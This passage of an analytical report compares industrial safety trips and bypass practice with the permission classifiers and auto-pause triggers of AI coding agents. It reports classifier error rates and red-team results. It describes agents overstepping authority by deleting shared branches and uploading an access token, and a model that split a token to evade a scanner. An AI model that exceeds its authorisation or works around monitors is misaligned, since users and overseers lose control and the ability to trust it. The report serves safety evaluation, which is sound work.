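The same arithmetic applies to the claim about false trips. Adding a second sensor in 1oo2 voting lowers the PFD by about 0.0083 but doubles the false trips. If the extra false trips led operators to bypass the trip for an additional 0.83% of the time, or about 72 hours a year, the second sensor would bring no safety benefit. In the worked example, though, it adds only 0.035 false trips a year, so each would have to lead to about 12 weeks of bypass to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely unless someone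 disables the trip and forgets about it.

The result is different with poor sensors. If each sensor failed high once every two years, the second sensor would add half a false trip a year, and six days of bypass after each false trip would be enough to cancel that sensor's benefit. So the claim matters much more for trips that act falsely every few months or years than for those that do so once every few decades.

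### Why bypassing at start-up is worse

The formula assumes that demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. This is usually wrong at start-up, when flows, levels and temperatures are changing, equipment may just have come back from repair, and operators use the bypass because the measurement is outside its normal range.

What matters is the share of demands that arrive during a bypass, and this can be much larger than the share of time. If demands are k times as frequent during the bypass as at other times, that share is

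f = kb / (kb + 1 − b)

and f takes the place of b in the formula for the effective PFD. The figures below are for the 2oo3 group, with 1% bypass and an average of one demand every ten years in total.

| Demand rate during bypass, relative to other times | Share of demands during bypass | Effective PFD | Average time between missed demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1% | 0.011 | 930 years |
| 5 times | 5% | 0.049 | 205 years |
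| 10 times | 9% | 0.092 | 108 years |
| 100 times | 50% | 0.50 | 20 years |

Without a bypass, the average time between missed demands would be about 14,000 years. The value of k is unknown for most trips. The old estimate that incidents are five times as common during start-up covers incidents of all kinds, so it is only a rough guide to demands on any one trip.

For a bypass like the one at Esso, k has little meaning because the demand came before the bypass. The crew bypassed the low-flow trip because the flow had stopped, which was the condition the trip existed to catch. The trip therefore could not act on the one demand that mattered, yet the simple formula would add only 0.0001 to its PFD, because the bypass lasted 53 minutes, or 0.01% of a year. The bypass at Bayer was similar. It lasted less than 19 hours, but a cold vessel was both the hazard and the reason the interlock was in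 the way.

Other layers of protection also tend to be weaker at such times, which violates the assumption that they fail independently. At Esso, the spare pump was out for maintenance and alarms were coming too fast to read. At Bayer, two interlocks were bypassed at the same time, and the operators were still learning a new control system with an unapproved procedure. Workers may also be more exposed to the hazard than usual, like the two men the Bayer control room sent to check the vent.

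A layer-of-protection analysis that gives a trip its calculated PFD is therefore accurate only if nobody bypasses the trip. CSB's *Bayer CropScience Pesticide Waste Tank Explosion* (2011) recommended that the company's hazard analyses specifically examine the risk of people intentionally bypassing safeguards. If a trip gets in the way of every start-up, analysts would have to assume that operators will bypass it when they most need it, and give it little or no credit for hazards that arise then.

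## How do plants cut false trips and bypasses without weakening protection?

Operators have little reason to bypass a trip that rarely acts falsely and does not block start-up. Extra sensors and 2oo3 voting prevent some false trips. Engineers can also move the trip point, add a short delay, shut down less of the plant, or remove a trip that adds no needed protection. Any of these changes can cause a missed trip, so engineers must first determine how much time and protection the plant can spare.

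### How long a trip can wait

Process safety time runs from the first failure to the hazardous event. Gould divides it into the time the process takes to reach the trip point and the time left after that. The trip's sensor, logic solver and valve have to finish responding within the second part.

Engineers often confuse the two. Ed Marszal, who heads Kenexis and sits on the IEC 61511 committee, said in January 2025 that the next edition would base the requirement on a new term, maximum equipment response time, which is measured only from when the sensing element itself reaches the trip point.

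Suppose a reactor runs at 150 °C and must not exceed 180 °C. If its cooling fails, the temperature climbs by 0.1 °C a second, so the process safety time is 300 seconds. The temperature sensor sits in a thermowell, a metal sleeve that protects it from the process fluid, and its reading lags by 40 seconds. The logic solver takes 2 seconds and the valve takes 10 seconds to close. The trip therefore needs 52 seconds in all. (These times are near the slow end of the typical ranges that Gould lists, and the example assumes that the temperature stops rising once the valve has closed.)

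With a trip point of 165 °C, the reactor takes 150 seconds to reach the trip point and another 150 seconds to reach 180 °C. The equipment needs 52 of the second 150 seconds, which leaves 98. An engineer can use some of that time for a confirmation delay, a timer that closes the valve only if the reading stays above the trip point. A brief disturbance or electrical spike then no longer shuts the reactor down, but a transmitter stuck at a high reading still does, because it outlasts any delay.

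A common rule of thumb is to keep the total response time below half the time available. The next table shows how much delay this allows at different trip points.

| Trip point | Time left before 180 °C | Longest delay under the half rule | Longest delay with no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 °C | 200 s | 48 s | 148 s |
| 165 °C | 150 s | 23 s | 98 s |
| 170 °C | 100 s | None | 48 s |
| 175 °C | 50 s | None | None (2 s too late) |

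A trip point of 160 °C allows the longest delay, but it is only 10 °C above the normal operating temperature, so ordinary temperature swings will reach it more often. A trip point of 175 °C would cause few false trips, but the valve would close too late.

The half rule leaves a margin because sensors and valves slow down as deposits build up and seals wear. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calculates that the rule lets the response time double over ten years, or grow by about 7% a year. At that rate, the sensor and valve in the example would need 100 seconds instead of 50 by the tenth year. They would then be too slow for a trip point of 170 °C, but a trip point of 165 °C would leave about 48 seconds to spare. A timer doesn't slow down with age, so the engineer could use nearly all of those 48 seconds for the delay, about twice what the half rule allows.

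Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary and suggests estimating the growth in response time for each type of equipment, for example 2% a year for valves on clean fluids. Kenexis rejects the rule and says the trip only needs to be faster than the time available. That is enough for new equipment, but a plant that leaves so narrow a margin has to measure the response time at its proof tests, as Dearden recommends. Otherwise it may not notice that a valve still closes but has become too slow.

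### A five-minute delay on a steam plant

Gould applied this reasoning to a heat and power project at a British refinery. Stations there lower the pressure of steam and cool it to 230 °C with sprayed water before it enters older carbon-steel piping with a design limit of 280 °C. If the spray water fails, a trip closes the station's inlet valve to protect the piping. But a loss of steam could set off other safety shutdowns across the refinery, so the designers had a strong reason to avoid unnecessary trips.

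The stations use two supplies of spray water, one at high pressure and one at medium pressure. The control system may be able to recover from a failure of the high-pressure supply alone by spraying more medium-pressure water, but it cannot recover if both supplies fail. A trip that acted as soon as the steam reached 280 °C would stop the station in both cases, before the control system had much chance to respond.

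Gould therefore proposed two trip points. At 280 °C a five-minute timer starts, and the trip acts if the steam is still too hot when the timer runs out. At 400 °C the trip acts at once. A simulation gave the following times from the failure of the spray water:

| Event | High-pressure spray lost | All spray lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steam reaches 280 °C | 44 s | 6 s |
| Steam reaches 400 °C | Never (levels off at 393 °C) | 3 min 47 s |
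| Logic solver orders the valve to close | 5 min 44 s | 3 min 47 s |
| Older pipe reaches 280 °C | 6 min 56 s | 5 min 6 s |
| Time available for the trip to act | 1 min 12 s | 1 min 19 s |

The delayed trip would not be enough by itself. If all the spray were lost, its timer would run out after 5 minutes and 6 seconds, just as the pipe reached its limit.

Gould estimates that the sensor, logic solver and valve need 15 to 60 seconds. At 60 seconds, they would use most of the 72 seconds available in the milder failure. The half rule, applied as in the reactor example, would limit the delay to about two minutes instead of five. Gould leaves the detailed calculation to the instrument engineers and says they can shorten the delay if necessary.

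The simulation left out any help from the control system, so it supports the claim that the trip would protect the pipe even if the recovery failed. It doesn't show that the recovery would succeed, which depends on controller settings that nobody would know until the plant was commissioned. The delay gives the refinery a chance to avoid a shutdown, but Gould doesn't report a case where it did.

### Alarms and better normal control

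A pre-trip alarm sounds before the measurement reaches the trip point, so an operator can correct the problem first. In the reactor example, an alarm at 155 °C would sound 100 seconds before the reading reached 165 °C. That may be enough time to start a spare cooling pump from the control room, but probably not to send someone to find out why the first pump stopped.

Companies differ on how much to rely on such alarms. Vaudrey and de Salis cite a survey of 225 companies in which 43% assumed that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk tenfold, while about a quarter assumed that it at most halves it. Too many alarms make a good response less likely. Before the 1994 accident at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, one operator faced 275 alarms in less than 11 minutes.

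Frequent real demands on a trip are a separate problem from false trips. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2019) says that a real demand should normally occur less than once a year, and that more frequent ones may point to a fault in the process design. If operators rely on a high-level trip to stop every filling of a tank, for example, an ordinary control could stop the pump at a lower level, so that the trip would have to act only if that control failed.

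Ansari and colleagues give a less obvious example from their oil facility. The pumps that remove water from the process have no emergency power. If the power fails, the water tank fills, oil and water back up through the system, and a high-level trip on the separators can stop production. Connecting the pumps to the emergency supply prevents this demand on the trip without changing the trip itself.

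### Stopping less of the plant

A false trip costs less if it stops only part of the plant. Ansari and colleagues use four levels of shutdown:

- Level 4 stops one piece of equipment.
- Level 3 stops one processing train, a complete line of equipment.
- Level 2 stops the whole plant but keeps the vessels under pressure.
- Level 1 stops the whole plant and releases the pressure.

Gould's steam plant also limits how far a shutdown spreads. Each of the five stations that feed the older piping has its own trip and inlet valve, so a faulty sensor at one station does not have to stop the other four.

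The shutdown still has to cover every part of the plant involved in the hazard. In Ansari and colleagues' facility, one drum collects liquid from the gas that the whole plant sends to the flare. A high liquid level in that drum triggers a level 2 shutdown, presumably because stopping one unit would not stop the flow from the others. For this trip, Ansari and colleagues recommend three transmitters in 2oo3 voting instead of a smaller shutdown.

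Stopping one unit can also cause problems in the units connected to it. In the chain of events described earlier, closing a single valve at a drum eventually stopped all production because the gas upstream had nowhere to go. A partial shutdown avoids this only if the rest of the plant can store, divert or reduce the flow in time.

### Removing trips that add no needed protection

Ansari and colleagues also recommend replacing one trip with an alarm. The trip closes the first separator's liquid outlet when the liquid level is low. Without it, the liquid could run out and gas at 20 bar could blow through into the second separator. But the second separator can withstand 20 bar, so they conclude that the trip adds no needed protection. A false low reading could stop production for three hours.

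For more complex cases, they propose assessing the risk as if the trip did not exist, with all other safeguards in their actual condition. The company can remove the trip if that risk is within its tolerable limit. Removing it makes the remaining safeguards more important, so frequently bypassing them would undermine the decision.

In their example, the first separator normally runs at 20 bar, but its relief valve opens only at 27 bar. If high pressure and a low level occurred there together, gas could enter the second vessel at more than its design pressure. The second vessel has a relief valve set at 20 bar, but they list it as sized for a blocked outlet or a fire and do not mention gas blowing through from the first separator. An engineer should confirm that the valve can handle that flow before removing the trip.

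It is unclear how many trips plants could remove in this way. Vaudrey and de Salis cite a 2001 report that nearly half of the safety instrumented functions in refineries were specified higher than necessary. The figure is old and second-hand, and a trip with too high a safety integrity level (SIL) may still be needed at a lower one. Ansari and colleagues assume one false trip per transmitter every ten years, and give no results from plants that made their changes.

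### Rules for bypasses

Even a well-designed trip needs an occasional bypass for testing or repair, and IEC 61511 sets conditions for it.

Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, quotes the main requirements of the 2016 edition of IEC 61511:

- The design must minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present (clause 11.7.2.2).
- Locks, passwords or similar measures must prevent unauthorised use of bypass switches (clause 11.7.2.3).
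- The plant must apply compensating measures, meaning temporary protection in place of the trip, and must tell operators how long the bypass may last (clause 16.2.3).
- The process may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found the compensating measures adequate (clause 16.2.4).

Clause 11.8.4 also requires the plant to define a maximum time for each bypass, as Kenexis explains. The standard does not require equipment that enforces the limit, but a note to clause 11.7.2.3 suggests considering enforced time limits and a cap on the number of bypasses active at once. A timer also has to cover every means of bypassing the trip, which the five-minute timer at Esso did not.

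According to Kenexis, the maximum bypass time should be the repair or test time that engineers assumed when they calculated the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD). For repairs this is often 72 hours. Marszal traces that figure to the case of a device that fails on Friday evening and has to wait for Monday's day shift.

Such a long limit does little harm if repairs are rare. Bypassing a whole trip for 72 hours once in 20 years adds about 0.0004 to its average probability of missing a demand. Doing so every year adds 0.008, more than the entire 0.005 allowed for the pipeline trip in the first section. A plant therefore needs to track each trip's total hours in bypass as well as the length of each bypass.

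The best compensating measure is another device that does the same job. Without one, a person usually has to take the trip's place. Kenexis says this person needs to know which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do, and must have enough time to do it. For the pipeline trip, an operator could watch a separate pressure gauge and close a valve by hand at 45 bar. But if the pressure could climb from 45 to 48 bar in a few seconds, the operator couldn't close the valve in time.

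The industry's basic rule, in Step Change in Safety's *Life Saving Rules*, is to obtain authorisation before overriding a safety control. Kenexis suggests treating each bypass as a temporary change to the plant, with a risk assessment and approval from instrument engineers, operations and management. The record stays open until someone confirms that the bypass is off.

Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, add that procedures should explain how to set a bypass, remove it and verify its removal. They also call for a log of active bypasses and a routine for passing this information to the next shift. Without that routine, the next shift may run the plant believing that a bypassed trip still works.

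Software can help with all this, though both Kenexis and Elliott's employer, Schneider Electric, sell it. Elliott recommends a feature that prevents an operator from removing a bypass while the measurement is past the trip point, because removing it would trip the plant at once. This avoids a false trip if the reading is wrong, but it keeps the protection off when it is needed if the reading is right.

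Rules are also hard to follow if the process cannot run without bypasses. AIChE describes an alumina plant where the slurry tended to solidify unless steam pressure kept it moving. Staff routinely disabled safeguards to keep production going. In 1999, the pressure rose after an electrical failure while the high-pressure interlock was bypassed and too many relief valves were disabled. A vessel burst, injuring 29 people. Staff at a plant like this are unlikely to keep using a stricter approval form for bypasses unless engineers also find a way to keep the slurry moving within the pressure limit.

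### Why a trip stays latched

A latched trip holds until someone resets it. In the reactor example, closing the feed valve would let the temperature fall below 165 °C. Without a latch, the valve would then reopen while the cooling was still broken, and the temperature would climb again, with each cycle placing another demand on the trip.

A reset can also bring a person to the equipment. At the facility Ansari and colleagues describe, someone has to reset each of nine shutdown valves by hand, on site, which takes 90 of the 150 minutes allowed for the restart. A worker beside the valve may notice a leak or damage that operators in the control room cannot see.

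The latch gives staff time to find the cause but does not ensure that they look for it. They can start by checking which signal triggered the trip and whether other instruments agree with it. If the others show normal conditions, the sensor is probably faulty, and a technician can test it. If the test finds nothing wrong, the cause is still unknown, and staff who record a "false trip" are guessing.

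Such a guess can leave a serious cause undiscovered. In June and August 2017, the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut the plant down. According to a US indictment unsealed in March 2022, intruders had installed malicious software designed to stop the safety system from working. The software caused a fault that triggered both shutdowns. Staff restarted the plant after the first shutdown without discovering the intruders. A deeper investigation after the second revealed them.

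Both shutdowns would count as false because process conditions did not require them, but they were also a sign that the plant's protection was no longer reliable. If the staff had bypassed the safety system to stop the false trips, they would have helped the attackers by disabling that protection themselves. Deliberate attacks are rare, but the same reasoning applies to a programming error or an intermittent wiring fault, which can cause a false trip one month and prevent a necessary one the next.

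### Comparing the record with the design

The calculations behind a trip assume certain rates of failures, demands and false trips. Once the plant is running, its staff can check these against the actual rates.

Hauge and Lundteigen recommend comparing the number of hidden dangerous failures found with the number expected, which is the number of devices multiplied by the operating time and the assumed failure rate. A plant with 500 smoke detectors and an assumed rate of one failure per million hours should expect about four failures a year. If it finds more, it should investigate the causes and consider testing more often.

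A single bad year is weak evidence that the assumed failure rate is wrong, because chance alone will produce five or more failures in over 40% of years even if the rate is right. Hauge and Lundteigen therefore set a stricter condition for changing the test interval. The plant should halve the test interval if the observed failure rate is more than twice the assumed rate and its whole 90% confidence interval lies above the assumed rate. It can consider doubling the test interval if the observed rate is less than half the assumed rate and the whole confidence interval lies below the assumed rate.

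Some companies instead track the share of tests that fail. Hauge and Lundteigen advise caution with this measure because it depends on how often the plant tests. A plant that tests its detectors twice as often finds about half as many failures per test, even though the detectors are no more reliable.

Staff can check false trips in a similar way. The 200 sensor groups with 2oo3 voting in the earlier example should together have about one false trip every three years. The chance of three in one year through bad luck alone is about 1 in 180, so a shared cause, such as a calibration error, would be more plausible.

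Someone has to classify every trip. Hauge and Lundteigen note that automatic shutdown reports usually record only whether each device worked. A person has to review them to identify the failures and establish whether the process needed the trip.

Real demands deserve as much attention as false trips, even when the trip works. The pipeline calculation assumed one demand in ten years. Suppose three demands occur in five years and the trip stops the flow each time. If the assumption were right, the chance of three or more demands in that time would be about 1.4%. If the true rate is 0.6 demands a year, ruptures will be six times as frequent as the company tolerates, even if every device is as reliable as the designers assumed.

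## Which automatic triggers withdraw autonomy from AI agents today, and how often do they err?

The closest AI counterparts to safety trips are in coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. In human-approval mode, an agent needs a person's consent before each consequential action, so a long task may stop every few minutes. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now offer modes in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in the person's place. If that model blocks too many actions, a demotion trigger (a rule that automatically moves the agent to a less autonomous mode) returns the decisions to the person.

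A block holds back one action, much as an interlock holds back one step of a process, while a demotion trigger withdraws autonomy from the whole session. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates only for blocks, so the error rate of demotion triggers has to be estimated.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. Anthropic wanted to prevent mistakes like those in its incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents were trying to complete their tasks but went further than the user had authorised.

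Auto mode handles each action as follows:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules that would let almost any command through.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because version control records them and a programmer can check them later.
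3. Everything else, including web requests and most commands, goes to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks the action. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and has instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage receives the same information but reasons step by step before answering. The classifier blocks the action only if this stage flags it too.
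5. After a block, the agent receives the denial with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block.

For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepares a command to delete every matching branch on the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the deletion cannot be undone and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

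The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get a command approved. It left out the tool output because a file or web page can contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted to hijack the agent. When the agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier therefore cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

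### The second stage makes false blocks rarer and misses more common

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary work by its staff, on dangerous actions from real sessions and on synthetic attempts to leak data. The classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

| Measure | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
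|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary work | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negatives, real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| False negatives, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The design resembles 2oo2 voting because the classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it. A false block requires both stages to be wrong, but a dangerous action gets through if either stage clears it. In the earlier worked example, 2oo2 voting cut false trips by a factor of 20 compared with a single sensor and doubled missed trips. Here, adding the second stage cuts false blocks by a factor of 21 and, for real actions, increases misses by a factor of about 2.6.

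By the table's figures, the second stage upholds about one in 21 of the first stage's false alarms (0.4/8.5). But it also clears about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage flagged, which lowers the share caught from 93.4% to about 83%.

The comparison with two sensors is inexact. A 2oo2 pair normally has identical sensors, whereas Anthropic deliberately made the first stage more cautious than the second. Both stages also use the same model and, except for the final instruction, the same input, so a request that misleads one may well mislead the other. Blocking an action if either stage flags it would correspond to 1oo2 voting. That would block at least 8.5% of harmless actions, and Anthropic would have to run the slower stage on far more actions.

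The 17% is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses among 52 actions. If those actions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. But Anthropic collected actions that an employee had denied or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

A safety trip that missed 17% of demands would not meet SIL 1, which allows at most 10%. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all checks, but does not present it as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

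In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic had not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

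Anthropic has since made the rule on consent more explicit. According to its November 2026 documentation, the user's message must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "You can force-push" does not lift the block unless the user also names the branch. The classifier also enforces prohibitions the user states, such as "don't push". However, it rereads the conversation each time, so a prohibition can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. A formal deny rule avoids this problem.

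### When repeated blocks end auto mode

Claude Code pauses auto mode and starts asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. According to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the session count continues until it triggers a pause itself. Users cannot change either threshold.

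The pause can be short, because a single click in the prompt both approves the disputed action and switches auto mode back on. In a plant, resetting a latched trip and restarting the process are usually separate steps.

In March 2026, Claude Code ended a run with no user present if the run reached either threshold. By September, it only refused the blocked action and let the agent keep working, and the November documentation says the same. An unattended agent therefore no longer loses its autonomy after repeated blocks, unless its operator has set up another way to answer permission requests.

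This gives a persistent agent more attempts. Suppose an agent tries one dangerous action after another, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts, 84% after 10 and 98% after 20. Real attempts would not be independent, since the classifier may block every variant of the same command. But a cap on the number of blocks still limits how many variants the agent can try.

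Some changes since March make the system more cautious when a check fails. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions, and Claude Code denies any action for which the server returns no verdict. This is like a de-energise-to-trip circuit, in which a broken wire closes the valve. It stops a failed check from letting a dangerous action through, but means a dropped connection can cause a false block. Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists a 6 November change that extended this approach to many users who have turned off usage reporting. If the server cannot check their action, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the action instead of falling back on the older classifier.

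### How often does the fallback rule act falsely?

Anthropic has not published how often auto mode pauses without good reason, but the 0.4% false-positive rate allows a rough estimate. If false blocks were independent, the chance of three harmless actions in a row being blocked would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. An agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks much sooner, after about 5,000 harmless actions, so it could lose its autonomy in a long session without having done anything wrong.

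False blocks are unlikely to be independent in practice. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. For example, without the information that a storage server belongs to the user's company, it may block every attempt to send a file there. If each retry after a false block had a 30% chance of another one, a run of three would begin about once in 2,800 actions. The 30% is an assumption, but the calculation shows how much a common cause matters, as it does for 2oo3 sensors. Three blocks by the same classifier are much weaker evidence of danger than three independent judgements would be.

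Many single blocks are probably false too, because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would correctly block about eight of every 10,000 actions and wrongly block about 40. Five out of six blocks would be false, even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

The number of blocks is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is doing useful work. But at the false-block rate Anthropic reports, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of a false block. To interpret the Gusto figure, someone would have to check how many of the denials were justified, as plant staff must do with trips.

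The fallback rule can also miss dangerous actions. It counts only blocked actions, so a dangerous action that the classifier approves does not count toward the pause. Edits to project files do not count either, because the classifier never receives them.

### The Apollo Research retest

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Before that, it worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for attacks the classifier missed. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broader set of failures.

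Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, mainly by giving it more context. Its input now includes, for example, whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

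The combined figure may somewhat overstate the new version's performance because Anthropic had used the shared attacks to improve the classifier. On the held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss about 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or just under 8%. So most of the improvement seems to have carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

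Anthropic does not report how the changes affected false positives. A classifier can miss fewer attacks by blocking more of everything, as the first stage shows. More context could plausibly reduce both kinds of error, as a better sensor does, but we can't tell from this result whether it did. Anthropic also warns that the 7% applies to attacks designed to defeat the classifier, not to ordinary use.

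The same announcement reports another test, in which auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. That study also measured how well people review such commands. The 11% and the 17% from March come from different commands and different versions of the classifier, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

### OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. It must request approval for anything beyond those limits, such as most network use. In Auto-review mode, a separate reviewing agent answers these requests instead of the user.

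Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- The reviewer denied seven. In four cases Codex continued by a safer route, and in three it stopped to ask the user.

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Auto-review reduced that to three, a factor of 240.

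According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation as of May 2026, Codex interrupts its current turn, meaning its work on the user's latest message, after three consecutive denials or ten within the last 50 reviews. Any other outcome resets the consecutive count. The user can approve one of the denied actions for a single retry, but the reviewer can deny it again. In Claude Code, by contrast, approving the prompted action restores auto mode.

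Both products have a threshold of three consecutive denials, but their second thresholds differ. Claude Code's is 20 blocks in a whole session, while Codex's is ten denials in the last 50 reviews. If false denials were independent and made up 0.9% of reviews, they would practically never reach Codex's threshold, however long the turn lasted, but they would eventually reach Claude Code's. However, Claude Code's threshold would catch an agent that attempted a forbidden action once in every 20 reviewed actions, because the count would reach 20 after 400 actions. Codex would be unlikely to interrupt that agent, because a window of 50 reviews would contain only two or three of its attempts.

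Trębacz and colleagues report the results below. The first row comes from real requests by Codex at OpenAI, and the others from datasets of dangerous behaviour.

| Test | Result | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved | 0.9% false positives |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied | 9.7% false negatives |
| Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% denied | 0.7% false negatives |
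| MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% caught | 3.9% false negatives |

They do not give the number of cases in any of these tests. The 0.9% also depends on the assumption that users were right to approve every request. If some of the requests were dangerous, the reviewer's denials may have been correct. On MonitoringBench, the reviewer gets credit for a whole session if it would reject any action in it, which is easier than catching each dangerous action.

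The prompt-injection result counts only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues also count destructive deletions and tampering with data, the share denied falls to 90.2%. They say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

These figures do not show which product blocks fewer harmless actions. Auto-review's false positives are 0.9% of the requests it reviews but about 0.07% of all Codex actions, because most actions stay in the sandbox and are not reviewed. Anthropic describes its sample as 10,000 tool calls but does not say how many were exempt from review. Anthropic's 0.4% rate could therefore be higher or lower than OpenAI's if both were measured the same way.

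Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's testers tricked the reviewer into approving some commands. They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks.

Other companies are adopting the same approach. Cursor (2026), which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, added an Auto-review mode to its command-line tool in June.

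### Pausing a session because of its overall direction

A review of single actions can miss a harmful plan whose steps each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case involving an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked its command for containing an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so that the scanner never received the complete token.

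OpenAI suspended the model's internal use after this and similar incidents. It then built a monitor that checks each whole session for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the agent and alert the user, who reviews the agent's actions and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

Pausing a session is more like a plant shutdown than blocking one action is, because all work in the session stops until a person responds. A false alarm therefore wastes more time. If the monitor wrongly pauses an overnight run at midnight and the user returns at eight, the agent loses eight hours, whereas after a false block by auto mode it may need only one retry.

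OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no error rates. The replays also varied by chance, because the model did not always misbehave in the same way.

At least one of the low-severity ratings seems too lenient. The model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. A plant would make the same mistake if it classified a missed trip as minor because the pressure happened to fall by itself.

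OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and later adjusted them to interrupt users less often. It says the adjustments did not weaken the safeguards and that it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after the model returned to use. Without counts of false alarms and misses from before and after the change, nobody outside the company can check whether it reduced false alarms but increased misses.

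### What outside testers found

Anthropic paid a third party, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against prompt injections in July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Much of that difference comes from the models. Without permission checks, attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time, and Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of those. The test also left out the protections built into each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards.

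Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different weakness and found a much less favourable result for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they describe as its first independent evaluation. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the permission were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions that followed (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

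The requests covered four routine tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting leftover files. *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Machine Heart's summary of the study, reports that the researchers varied how precisely the user described the target, how many objects the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, judged whether each action was authorised, and people verified its judgements.

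The study covered 253 actions that changed something. Combining the totals in Machine Heart's summary with the percentages in the paper gives this breakdown:

| Route | Unauthorised actions | Of these, let through | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits exempt from review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
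| Total | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The exemption for file edits accounts for 51 of the 115 misses. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying files instead, which achieved the same effect without review. This was most common when the agent was deleting leftover files, a task where auto mode missed 92.9% of unauthorised actions. If the classifier had reviewed the edits and performed as it did on other actions, it would still have missed about 70% of unauthorised actions, so the exemption is not the main reason for the high miss rate.

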